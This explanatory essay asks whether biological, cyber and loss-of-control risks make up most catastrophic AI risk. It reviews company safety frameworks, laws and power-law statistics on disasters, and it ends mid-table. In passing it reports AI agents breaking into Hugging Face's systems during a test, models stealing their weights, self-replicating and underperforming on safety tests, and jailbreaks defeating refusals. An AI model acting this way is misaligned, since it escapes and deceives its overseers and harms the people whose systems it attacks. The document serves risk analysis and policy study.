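# Do biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks make up most of the catastrophic risk from AI?

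## The claim and the terms it uses

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems cause, or help people cause, harm on the scale of a severe pandemic, a major war or the breakdown of institutions that whole societies rely on. Since 2023, several companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies for managing this risk. The companies test new models for dangerous abilities and plan stronger protections for models that have them. Most of that testing concerns biological weapons (often grouped with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as CBRN), cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily stop them.

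The concentration claim is that these three domains together make up most of the catastrophic risk from AI. All other catastrophic AI risk, from financial crashes to hazards that nobody has yet thought of, is the remainder. If the claim is true, a short list of safeguards could do most of the work. The argument for that conclusion has four premises:

1. Catastrophic risk from AI falls very unevenly across domains.
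2. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control hold most of it.
3. The remainder adds up to little.
4. Effective safeguards exist for the three domains.
5. Therefore targeted safeguards (measures aimed at one domain, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA) capture most of the reduction in risk that anyone can achieve.

### Probability, severity and thresholds

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) takes its definition of a hazard, a potential source of harm, from safety standards. For example, an AI model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is a hazard. Each hazard has a probability, the chance that it leads to a harmful event in a given period, and a severity, the size of the harm if it does. Expected loss is probability multiplied by severity. A 1% chance of an event that would kill a million people has an expected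 loss of 10,000 deaths, which is an average over the possible outcomes.

The threshold is the amount of harm at which an event counts as catastrophic, and writers on AI risk set it at very different levels. *Pre Frontier Safety Framework*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sets it at thousands of deaths or the equivalent of billions of dollars in damage. The survey of 272 experts in *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* covered events with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible effects on the scale of a civilisation. Chin refers to several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the risk policy of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, gives no number and refers instead to existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

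These differences change which events count as catastrophic. The 2017 NotPetya malware attack did about $10 billion of damage by a common estimate, which meets METR's threshold but is only a tenth of the survey's. A definition that counts either deaths or financial damage treats the domains differently, because a cyberattack can cause $100 billion in damage while killing few people.

A domain's share is the proportion of total catastrophic risk that comes from it, for a stated threshold and period. An invented example shows how much it matters to state both. It assumes a period of ten years, a threshold of one million deaths, and hazards that can each cause events of only one size.

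| Hazard | Chance in ten years | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 1% | 20 million | 200,000 |
| Cyberattack | 2% | 1 million | 20,000 |
| Loss of control | 0.5% | 100 million | 500,000 |
| Thirty other hazards, each | 0.2% | 2 million | 4,000 (120,000 for all thirty) |

The three domains account for 720,000 of the 840,000 expected deaths (86%) but only 0.035 of the 0.095 expected catastrophes (37%). Whether they make up "most of the risk" therefore depends on whether risk means expected deaths or the expected number of catastrophes. If the threshold for a catastrophe rises to ten million deaths, cyberattacks and the thirty other hazards no longer count, and biological and loss-of-control risks make up all of the risk.

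A risk factor, unlike a hazard, causes harm by making hazards more likely or more severe. The usual example is a race between developers. Anthropic describes how a race could raise the danger: if one developer pauses to build protections and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Suppose that a race had raised every probability in the table by a third. Ending it would then remove a quarter of the expected deaths in every row, or 210,000 in all, which is more than the expected deaths from biological attacks. The race has no row in the table, because even a complete list of hazards does not show how many deaths a measure against a risk factor would prevent.

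### How the premises can fail

If the risk is spread evenly, premise 1 is false, but premise 2 can still be true. With four domains of equal risk, for example, any three make up 75% of the total. Fewer, broader domains make a high share easier to reach, which is one reason to check how an author defines the domains before interpreting a percentage.

Premise 2 fails if the risk is concentrated somewhere else, which could be war. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* ranks war as the biggest threat among the kinds of misuse it covers, because of its severity and its clear routes to large-scale damage. Whether this counts against the premise again depends on how the three domains are defined, because a war may involve biological weapons and cyberattacks.

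Premise 3 is stronger than premise 2 and can be false when premise 2 is true. If the table had a hundred small hazards instead of thirty, each as minor as before, the three domains would still account for a majority of the expected deaths, at 64%. But the other hazards would account for 36%, which few people would call little.

The conclusion does not follow from the first three premises alone, because it also depends on what people can do about the risk, which is the subject of the fourth. The first three look sound in the original table. Suppose that targeted safeguards halve the danger from biological attacks and cyberattacks but reduce the danger from loss of control by only a tenth, because nobody knows how to do better. They would prevent 160,000 expected deaths, about 19% of the total and fewer than the 210,000 that ending the race would prevent. If the safeguards instead cut the danger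 in all three domains by four-fifths, they would prevent 576,000, and even a perfect defence against the remaining risks could add only 120,000. The conclusion holds only in the second case, although the shares of risk are the same in both.

The evidence on premise 4 is uneven. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described getting models to reliably refuse dangerous requests as an unsolved problem. Users could "jailbreak" models, meaning they could write prompts that got the models to break their rules. He had also pointed out in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) that anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) may be able to undo its refusal training. Refusal training therefore does little to prevent misuse of models whose developers publish the weights.

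Some of this has improved. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from February 2026, that without its policy the company would not have become as robust to jailbreaks for uses in which AI helps novices make chemical and biological weapons. He is "pretty uncertain" whether the result was worth the effort, and he does not put this danger in the "maximal-stakes category". He sees no plausible way to reach comparable protection against state-backed attackers within about two years, short of a pause in AI development or measures nearly as drastic. So the safeguards with the best record cover a danger that one of their main advocates does not rank among the very worst. This is one person's judgement, but he has reason to be proud of the work.

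### Who has made the claim

Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) gives the fullest public account of why to single out certain AI dangers. A tripwire is an ability that should trigger costly protections, and if necessary a delay, once an AI model has it. Karnofsky noted that companies had published tripwires with little explanation of how they chose them, and he set out five criteria of his own.

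There must be a plausible account of how the ability would endanger society. The risk must be hard to reduce, since a danger with a cheap and quick remedy needs no commitment years ahead. The possible damage must be very high, meaning either a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. The ability must be described precisely enough to guide the design of a test for it. It must also be an ability that might emerge relatively soon.

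Karnofsky talked with company teams, with staff of the American and British AI safety institutes and with subject specialists, made rough damage estimates with collaborators, and came out with six tripwires:

- advising a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- lifting a moderately resourced state's chemical or biological weapons programme to the level of a top team of experts;
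- making professional persuasion, such as election campaigning, dramatically more cost-effective;
- bringing a moderately resourced state's cyber operations up to par with those of the top intelligence services;
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software vulnerabilities;
- automating, or dramatically accelerating, research on AI itself.

This selection only partly matches the three domains. Persuasion lies outside them. The two cyber entries fit, but Karnofsky thinks the case for very high damage there is "probably not as strong" as for some of the others. He thinks attacks using newly found vulnerabilities could plausibly cause tens of billions of dollars in damage a year, compared with trillions for a pandemic. Automated AI research is linked to loss of control, since fast-changing methods could produce models with dangerous goals of their own. It could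 also give one company or country a sudden lead over the rest of the world and bring on the chemical, biological and cyber dangers sooner. In the terms used above, it is largely a risk factor.

Nor do the criteria measure shares. A hazard can carry a great deal of risk and still miss the list because nobody can yet write a test for it, or because it lies further off. Karnofsky also left out abilities that depend on physical presence, and some for which another tripwire could serve as an early warning. His test for inclusion is in principle a comparison of costs and benefits: protections should prevent more expected damage than they cost. A domain can pass that test whether it holds 5% of the total risk or 60%, so a company can defend its work on biological weapons without believing the concentration claim at all. Karnofsky calls his list not exhaustive, mentions robotics and surveillance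 as possible additions, and asks for a formal exercise to map all plausible threats. He never describes the remainder as small. (He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

Other authors who rank the three domains high also claim only that they are the largest risks, among the largest, or the most urgent. Anthropic writes that its policy addresses the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, which are not the only risks it considers important. *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024) calls biological weapons "one of the most dangerous risks" from advanced AI, in a list it describes as not comprehensive. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls AI-enhanced cyberattacks and biological weapons "uniquely dangerous" in the near term. Chin includes CBRN weapons, cyber offence and sudden loss of control because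 leading companies usually test for them, then adds gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk as separate credible catastrophes.

No one seems to have defended the strong form, that the rest is negligible, in print. The closest is a reader's comment on the paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which concerns only one domain. The commenter holds that aligning a superintelligent AI (making sure that it pursues the goals people intend) is by far the most important issue, and that the other problems in the paper will mostly never arise because they presuppose that humans stay in charge. This is at least an argument for premise 3, because a large enough catastrophe in one domain would leave no room for the others, but it works only for someone who thinks loss of control very likely. The paper itself concludes the opposite, that a "single-issue voter on AI" is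 probably making a mistake.

### The case against a short list

Opponents of the concentration claim start from the fact that AI is a general-purpose technology. People will build it into finance, medicine, armies, government and the media, and each use brings ways to fail. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told The Guardian in November 2023 that AI presents "a very large number of dangerous scenarios", each fairly improbable, which together threaten civilisation. He contrasted this with nuclear weapons, where everyone understands the one big scenario. His example was a financial system full of products that only AI can understand, so that nobody can regulate it or explain its collapse.

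Harari gave no probabilities, and the number of scenarios alone doesn't show how much of the risk they make up. In the invented table, thirty small hazards accounted for 14% of expected deaths and a hundred accounted for 36%. Harari also said that a financial crisis would be catastrophic but not existential in itself, though it might set off wars that were. His example is therefore a hazard in the remainder if the threshold is $100 billion, but only a risk factor if the threshold is human extinction.

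A more careful version comes from the Oxford philosopher Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. He lists harms that AI might cause, including cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance, biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power. His central claim is that these harms interact and together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, because they reduce society's capacity to respond. Unemployment and inequality cause unrest and weaken the state, disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is, and wealthy people who can protect themselves have less reason to fix it. If Bales is right, adding up rows can't give the size of the remainder, because the figure in each row depends on what happens in the others.

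Bales aims to show only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study. He deliberately leaves out ways AI might help, such as by improving cyber defence, and cases where the reaction to one harm reduces another. His argument is therefore of little use for estimating the size of the remainder, though it does weaken confidence that the remainder is small.

The best reply for a defender of premise 3 is in Karnofsky's remarks on fraud. AI could make fraud much easier, but early cases would lead banks to invest in detection, perhaps with the same AI, before the losses became overwhelming. Many hazards in the remainder may also start small and give people time to adapt, whereas a released pathogen may give them very little. Bales answers that adaptation draws on a limited stock of money, staff and attention. He cites Covid-19, which at its peaks left British health services with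 little spare capacity, and argues that frequent large harms from AI could overload institutions in the same way. Fraud on its own is probably manageable, but it would be harder to manage in the same years as mass unemployment and repeated attacks on infrastructure. Neither Karnofsky nor Bales has evidence on how often the hazards would coincide.

The interactions also make it harder to separate the three domains from the rest. Bales thinks that an AI takeover would be more likely to succeed in a society already weakened by other AI harms, and that power might already have passed to AI systems without any attempt to seize it. Deaths from such a takeover could go into the loss-of-control row, which would support the concentration claim, or into the rows for disinformation and inequality, which would count against it. Bales mentions the danger of double counting but proposes no rule for dividing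 the harm.

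## How laws and company frameworks choose which risks to list

Companies and legislators have still had to settle on categories, because a developer can test a model only for dangers that somebody has named. Most of them name biological weapons, cyberattacks and some form of loss of control. Whether these lists reflect a judgment that the three domains hold most of the risk depends on how companies and legislators chose the categories, and how independently they did so.

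### What the lists contain

OpenAI is the easiest company to follow because it has published three lists and explained some of the changes. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (an AI system's ability to speed up AI research). In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and OpenAI uses it alongside the Preparedness Framework.

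Chin reports that the safety frameworks of leading companies generally provide for tests of dangerous capabilities. He adds that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, identifies CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour as the current areas of consensus.

Public bodies vary more in how they list risks. The EU code names four risks and requires developers to look for others. The International AI Safety Report, which a large panel of independent experts writes for governments, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024, divides risks into those that come from the technology itself (flaws in models, data and systems) and those that arise in its use, which it groups by the area of life they affect.

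| List | Biological and related weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Outside the three domains | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2023 | CBRN | Cybersecurity | Model autonomy | Persuasion | Hundreds of billions of dollars, or severe harm to or death of "many individuals" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement | None | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
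| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in a single incident |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation, and a duty to look for other risks | No number |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks by an AI without meaningful human oversight | Evading the developer's or user's control; serious crimes by an AI without oversight | None | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion, in a single incident |
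| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Crime using AI-generated content, manipulation, unreliable systems, effects on jobs and on human autonomy | No number |
| China's framework, 2024 | No heading of its own | Cyberspace risks | No heading of its own | Flaws in models, data and systems; real-world, cognitive and ethical risks | No number |

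California's law limits catastrophic risk to large-scale harm that a model causes in one of the listed ways. Under this definition, biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks make up all catastrophic risk, and would do so even if AI did far more damage in some other way.

The thresholds also differ a great deal, even within one company. An AI-assisted poisoning that killed 200 people and injured few others would meet the threshold in OpenAI's 2026 document but not the one in its 2025 document. The same is true of a cyberattack that did $10 billion of damage, as NotPetya did. New York's RAISE Act also defines the risks it covers by deaths and dollars of damage.

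The entries in the loss-of-control column differ the most. OpenAI's 2025 entry is about AI research moving so fast that the company could become unable to oversee its systems. California's entry is about an AI that escapes someone's control or commits a crime. Authors disagree about whether these belong to one category or several, and counting them as one makes the lists appear to agree more.

### OpenAI's five tests

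Few authors publish a rule for choosing risks, and OpenAI's is the most explicit. In 2023 the company gave mostly practical reasons for its categories. Separate categories let it tailor tests to each danger, put specialists to work on each and choose narrow protections in place of disruptive general ones. It also wanted "a relatively compact set". In 2025 it replaced these reasons with five tests. OpenAI tracks a capability closely, and prepares safeguards for it, only if the risk passes all five:

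- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible scenario leads to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale, with those actors or for that cost, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
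- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or they have no feasible way to prevent or repair it once it is under way.

Requiring a causal path excludes vague fears, but it also excludes hazards that nobody has thought of and hazards that involve too many actors for anyone to map the path. If thousands of AI trading systems built by different firms together crashed a financial market, it would be hard to trace the crash to one capability of one model. That difficulty is weak evidence of how likely such a crash is. Leaving out hazards without a known path is reasonable for a company that has to design tests, but OpenAI did not claim that the hazards it left out carry no risk.

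How easily a risk can be measured has even less to do with its size. OpenAI included nuclear weapons in its CBRN category in 2023, but in 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its "Research Categories", a second tier for dangers that it studies but does not formally track. One reason was that a would-be bomb maker needs fissile material, special equipment and scarce expertise. This makes a catastrophe less likely, so it does affect how much of the total risk is nuclear. The other reason was that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which would be just as true if the danger were enormous. OpenAI added that nuclear risks are likely to be of "substantially greater severity" than radiological ones. So it put a hazard that it considers very severe in its second tier, partly because it cannot measure that hazard properly.

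Of the five tests, only the severity test directly concerns size. Applying OpenAI's threshold does not distort an estimate of each risk's share of the catastrophic total, because it removes only harms that are by definition not catastrophic. But the test does not distinguish a hazard that could kill ten thousand people from one that could kill a billion, and it requires only that the harm be plausible. California's law and OpenAI's 2026 document also count only single incidents, which excludes more. A thousand separate frauds of $500 million each would cost $500 billion, but none would count.

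OpenAI's "net new" test favours hazards that AI creates over large existing dangers that AI makes somewhat worse. Suppose AI raises the chance of a war that would kill 50 million people from 1% to 1.2% over some period, and also gives small groups a wholly new way to kill a million people, with a 1% chance that one of them does so. The higher risk of war adds 100,000 expected deaths and the new weapon adds 10,000, but only the weapon passes the test, because states could already fight such a war in 2021. This happens even though OpenAI's wording is fairly generous, since an old kind of attack counts as new if AI makes it much cheaper or available to new people.

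Slow and reversible harms, such as unemployment, repairable environmental damage and a gradual loss of trust in public institutions, fail the last test. A sensible argument for leaving them to others is that people who see a harm coming have time to adapt, though Bales doubts that overstretched institutions would manage it. A slow harm that becomes irreversible could still pass. Chin's category of gradual loss of control might pass for this reason but fail on measurability.

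These tests all concern what a model can do, so a risk factor that lies in how companies behave, such as a race between developers, doesn't fit among them. The same document addresses competition elsewhere, in a clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it must announce the change, and its protections must remain stronger than the rival's. When the framework appeared, Fortune (2025) contrasted this clause with OpenAI's earlier rule that it would release nothing above a "medium" risk. So OpenAI foresees that competition could change how much protection the public gets, but no category on its list measures that effect.

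Every hazard in the invented table of ten-year risks would kill at least a million people, so all of them pass the severity test. If each of the thirty small hazards failed one of the other four tests, OpenAI's procedure would list exactly three domains, and the remainder would account for 14% of the expected deaths. With a hundred such hazards, the list would be the same, but the remainder would account for 36%.

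In Chin's summary, the EU's code selects systemic risks by whether they are specific to advanced capabilities, have a significant impact, move at high velocity, compound or cascade, are difficult or impossible to reverse, and are asymmetric in their impact. Several of these criteria resemble OpenAI's tests, but the one on compounding or cascading does not, and it makes the interacting harms that Bales describes more likely to be listed. Chin's summary also has no counterpart to OpenAI's "measurable" test. Either difference could help to explain why the EU names manipulation and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework omits it, though neither body has said so.

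### Persuasion, nuclear weapons and autonomy

OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its list does not seem to have followed a change in its estimate of the risk, which suggests that such lists do not track shares of risk. In 2023 OpenAI reserved its highest level of concern about persuasion for a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest, and it described such a model as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and interfering with democracy. In April 2025 it removed the category, writing that persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It said it would rely on product rules, including a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigating misuse after release.

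The second reason is about who should act, and it could be right even if persuasion carries a large share of the risk. The first reason, about severity, is hard to reconcile with the earlier description, since a model that could control nation-states would surely do severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz made this objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* by quoting the company's old threshold. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society but argued that OpenAI must still do its part. OpenAI might have replied that such a persuasive model is not plausible, but it did not give that reason.

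Within months of OpenAI dropping persuasion from its list, others added manipulation to theirs. The EU's code named harmful manipulation in July 2025, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added it to its own framework that September. By May 2026, thirteen months after dropping it, OpenAI had included it again, this time in a separate document written for regulators. OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory". It describes three tiers of capability for each of the other categories but none for manipulation, because it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The best explanation for the category's return is that the company now had laws and codes to comply with.

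Nuclear and radiological weapons also returned in OpenAI's 2026 document, as part of "CBRN", but with less change in substance. The tiers that trigger stronger protections mention only biological and chemical threats, and the explanation of why nuclear risks are hard to study repeats the 2025 text almost word for word. OpenAI has in substance kept its 2025 position, although its category names have changed twice.

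OpenAI's changes to how it lists loss-of-control risks are harder to interpret. Its 2023 category of model autonomy included an AI that survives and copies itself on the internet, one that steals its own weights, and one that does AI research unaided. In 2025 OpenAI kept only the AI research part as a tracked category. It moved autonomous replication and the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction to the research tier, because its accounts of how they would cause harm were "not yet sufficiently mature". The same tier includes deliberate underperformance on safety tests and the undermining of safeguards. Much of what people ordinarily mean by loss of control was therefore left off the main list for lack of a developed threat model. OpenAI still seems to take these dangers seriously, since it promised to work on them and requires extra evidence of protection against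 misaligned models once a model has dangerous abilities in any tracked category.

OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework again. In July 2026 its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber skills. Soon afterwards OpenAI found early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" cyber level, the highest in the framework. Axios reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), that the company was rewriting the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI more mildly promised to "evolve" the framework and said that a broader approach has to extend beyond it, but added no category of risk.

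OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its framework by early December 2026. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI used the framework's April 2025 wording to judge that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level, although it had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) arranges protections by stage of a model's life (research, internal use, public release) and by layers such as sandboxing and monitoring.

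That arrangement has an advantage over a list of hazards, because cutting a training cluster off from the internet protects against some dangers that nobody has named. It also avoids a classification problem exposed by the Hugging Face incident, a cyberattack that no human had ordered. OpenAI describes two ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm, through malicious users and through unauthorised actions by the model itself. The second could be classified as either cyber risk or loss of control. The choice changes each domain's share of the risk but not their combined share.

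### What agreement between lists is worth

Agreement among the lists supports the claim that the three domains make up most of the catastrophic risk only to the extent that the lists would have been different if the claim were false. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that the three domains dominate. Suppose also that a company would list these three with a probability of 90% if they dominate and 70% if they don't, because they are the dangers it can test for in either case. Seeing one such list should raise the person's probability to 56%, and seeing five independently chosen lists should raise it to 78%. If the other four companies copied the first, the probability should stay at 56%.

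The real lists fall between those extremes, and much of their content is borrowed. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly informed its five tests, and that it consults the Frontier Model Forum and government bodies when it assesses risks. OpenAI's 2026 document draws on METR's proposal for company policies of this kind and takes much of its definition of loss of control from Californian law, including the list of crimes. Chin, who is not a developer, also took half of his list from company practice.

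The choice of which risks to list can also shape the evidence about them. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, present a way to estimate risk itself, which most frameworks do not do. They point out that company thresholds measure only capabilities, which are a source of risk. Their method breaks an attack into steps, estimates the chance of success at each one and multiplies through to get the expected damage. They designed it for the four risks in the EU's code and began with cyberattacks, because AI is already raising that risk and because it is easier to quantify. They do not claim that the method works for diffuse risks such as disruption of the labour market. These are reasonable choices for a new method, but if others follow them, the listed hazards will have careful estimates and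 the unlisted ones will have none. The listed hazards may then look larger because more people have studied them.

Developers also choose risks they can control. A company can test whether its model gives useful advice on growing a pathogen and can train the model to refuse. It can do much less about a war, a financial panic or the combined effect of many firms' products on employment. A list of what a developer should check before releasing a model covers the developer's part of the work of reducing risk, much as a car maker's safety tests cover brakes but not road design. The list therefore doesn't show what share of the total risk comes from the dangers on it.

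Still, the agreement between the lists is some evidence about which risks are most serious. Every body that published criteria considered how bad the harm could be, and the EU's criteria include impact and reversibility as well as speed. The International AI Safety Report also lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, even though its experts have no model to release and don't need to limit themselves to what a developer can measure. In 2023 OpenAI called its own thresholds speculative, and less than three years later it judged that one of its models had crossed the highest cyber threshold. That is a judgement about capability, and no cyber catastrophe has followed, but it suggests that the people who put cyberattacks on the early lists had identified a real danger.

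This reply supports including the three domains much better than it supports excluding everything else. An author has to find a serious case for a hazard before including it, and when several authors with different duties include the same hazard, the case is probably good. A hazard can be missing because it is unlikely, because nobody can test for it, because it existed before AI, because it would unfold slowly, or because another agency deals with it. Only the first reason means that its share of the risk is small.

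The lists that least needed to be short include more than biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The International AI Safety Report also covers effects on jobs and on human autonomy. The EU's code adds manipulation and requires developers to look for other risks. Chin lists six risks and remarks that the choice and grouping of catastrophic risks in the literature seem "fairly subjective". OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its own list was "almost certainly not exhaustive", and it planned to keep searching for categories of catastrophic risk that it did not yet know about.

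## The arithmetic of concentrated risk

Lists of risks don't show how the risk divides among them, so a defender of the concentration claim needs other evidence that a few domains, or kinds of hazard, account for most of it. The history of disasters isn't enough to show this. A few pandemics and wars have killed more people than thousands of smaller disasters put together, a pattern statisticians call heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large values make up much of the total. But losses that are concentrated in a few events could still be spread evenly over domains.

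An invented example has ten hazards, each with the same chances of causing harm over ten years:

| Deaths in the event | Chance in ten years, for each hazard | Expected deaths, for each hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 100,000 |

Each of the ten hazards carries 111,000 expected deaths, 90% of them from the largest kind of event. Because the hazards are equal, any three make up exactly 30% of the risk. A planner would therefore learn nothing about which hazards to guard against from proof that nearly all the risk comes from rare, enormous events.

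A domain can also account for a large share of a country's accidental deaths without ever causing a large event. Car crashes, for example, kill many people, but only a few at a time. Cirillo and Taleb (2020) warn in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* that comparing deaths from epidemics with deaths from car accidents is a common and harmful mistake, because only epidemic deaths can multiply.

Heavy tails over events also make past deaths look more concentrated than the risk was. Suppose that one of the ten hazards causes an event with 100 million deaths in some century. Over the same century, we would expect the ten hazards together to cause about ten events of the smallest kind and one of the middle kind, for a total of 1.1 million deaths. The unlucky hazard would then account for about 99% of all deaths. A historian would conclude that this hazard dominated the risk, although all ten were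 equally dangerous.

### Why a very large total usually comes from one event

The standard model of heavy-tailed losses is the power law. As Newman explains in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, the probability of a value x is proportional to x^−α, where a higher exponent α makes large values become rare more quickly. The chance of a value of at least x falls as x^−(α − 1).

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) fitted this model to the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found an α of 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. On that estimate, wars with at least a million battle deaths are about 30% as common as wars with at least 100,000. Because deaths rise tenfold while frequency falls only about threefold, the largest wars contribute most of the expected deaths. Clauset uses the heights of Americans to show how strange such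 a distribution is. If heights followed a power law with the real average of 1.7 metres, about 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

Newman shows that a power law with an α of 2 or less has no finite mean. Any real sample has an average, but the average never settles, because each new largest event can move it a long way. No event can kill more people than are alive, so deaths have an upper limit. Cirillo and Taleb built that limit into their model of epidemics and got a mean of 7 million deaths per epidemic, compared with 4.9 million from averaging the historical data. The difference comes from epidemics larger than any that has yet happened.

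When losses are heavy-tailed, a very large total usually comes from one very large loss. Probability theorists call this the principle of a single big jump. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables (2015)* contrasts it with light-tailed quantities, where the two terms of a large sum contribute equally. Human height is light-tailed, so two people with a combined height of four metres are probably both about two metres tall.

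A simple case shows how strong the effect is. Two independent disasters each kill at least 1,000 people, and each has a 1/x chance of killing at least x thousand. The chance that their combined death toll exceeds a million is 0.2014%, and the chance that at least one of them kills more than a million alone is 0.1999%. So in about 99% of the cases where the total exceeds a million, a single disaster killed more than a million people.

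Deaths from past epidemics fit this pattern. Cirillo and Taleb listed 72 epidemics since 429 BC that killed more than 1,000 people each, with a median toll of 76,000. Their central estimates add up to about 351 million deaths. The Black Death accounts for 39% of that total, and adding the Plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu brings the share to 74%. The 36 smallest epidemics together killed about 560,000 people, less than 0.2% of the total. The list dates from April 2020 and includes only about 130,000 Covid-19 deaths, but with a later figure in the millions, a few epidemics would still account for most of the deaths.

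Wars are similar. The median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 soldiers, according to Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years. Conflicts with more than 500,000 deaths occurred about every 24 years on average, and those with more than 50 million about every 346 years. The second death threshold is a hundred times higher, but conflicts that exceed it are only about 14 times as rare, though the longer interval is estimated from very few cases.

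The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt found a milder pattern when he combined wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. Since 1500, events that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade have occurred about twice a century, and he estimates that those killing 10% occur about once every five centuries. Events ten times as deadly are therefore about a tenth as frequent, so each tenfold range of severity accounts for roughly the same number of expected deaths.

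Researchers disagree about how heavy the tails are. For epidemics, Cirillo and Taleb's estimate implies that the chance of at least x deaths falls roughly as x^−α, with α = 0.62. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails (2015)*, which covers epidemics from 1900 to 2015, puts α at 1.05, a much thinner tail. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, Corral (2020) reanalysed Cirillo and Taleb's data and got an α of 0.34 for epidemics above about 33,000 deaths, but the estimate kept rising as he raised the cut-off. He concluded that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits the data equally well. A log-normal distribution has a finite mean and gives a lower probability to the most extreme epidemics than a power law does.

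The dispute over the distribution matters more for the size of the worst case than for whether one event can dominate the total. Corral simulated 72 epidemics from his log-normal distribution, and the largest accounted for about the same share of all deaths as the Black Death does in the real data. How much weight to give epidemics larger than any on record remains uncertain. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics (2020)* notes that the power law is the more cautious choice for managing risk, but also that statistics from earlier centuries have limited use today, because combining old and modern epidemics mixes different distributions. Pandemics that people start with the help of AI would come from yet another distribution.

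### How much the three largest hazards hold

Concentration over domains needs a measure of its own. A convenient model ranks the hazards from largest to smallest and makes the risk of the i-th hazard proportional to 1/i^s. When s is 1, the second hazard carries half as much risk as the first and the third carries a third as much. A higher s means a steeper fall. With n hazards, the share of the top three is:

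(1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s) ÷ (1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … + 1/n^s)

For 24 hazards and an s of 1, the top line is 1.83 and the bottom line is 3.78, which gives 49%. Other values give very different answers:

| s | Top three of 24 hazards | Top three of 1,000 hazards | Limit as the list grows |
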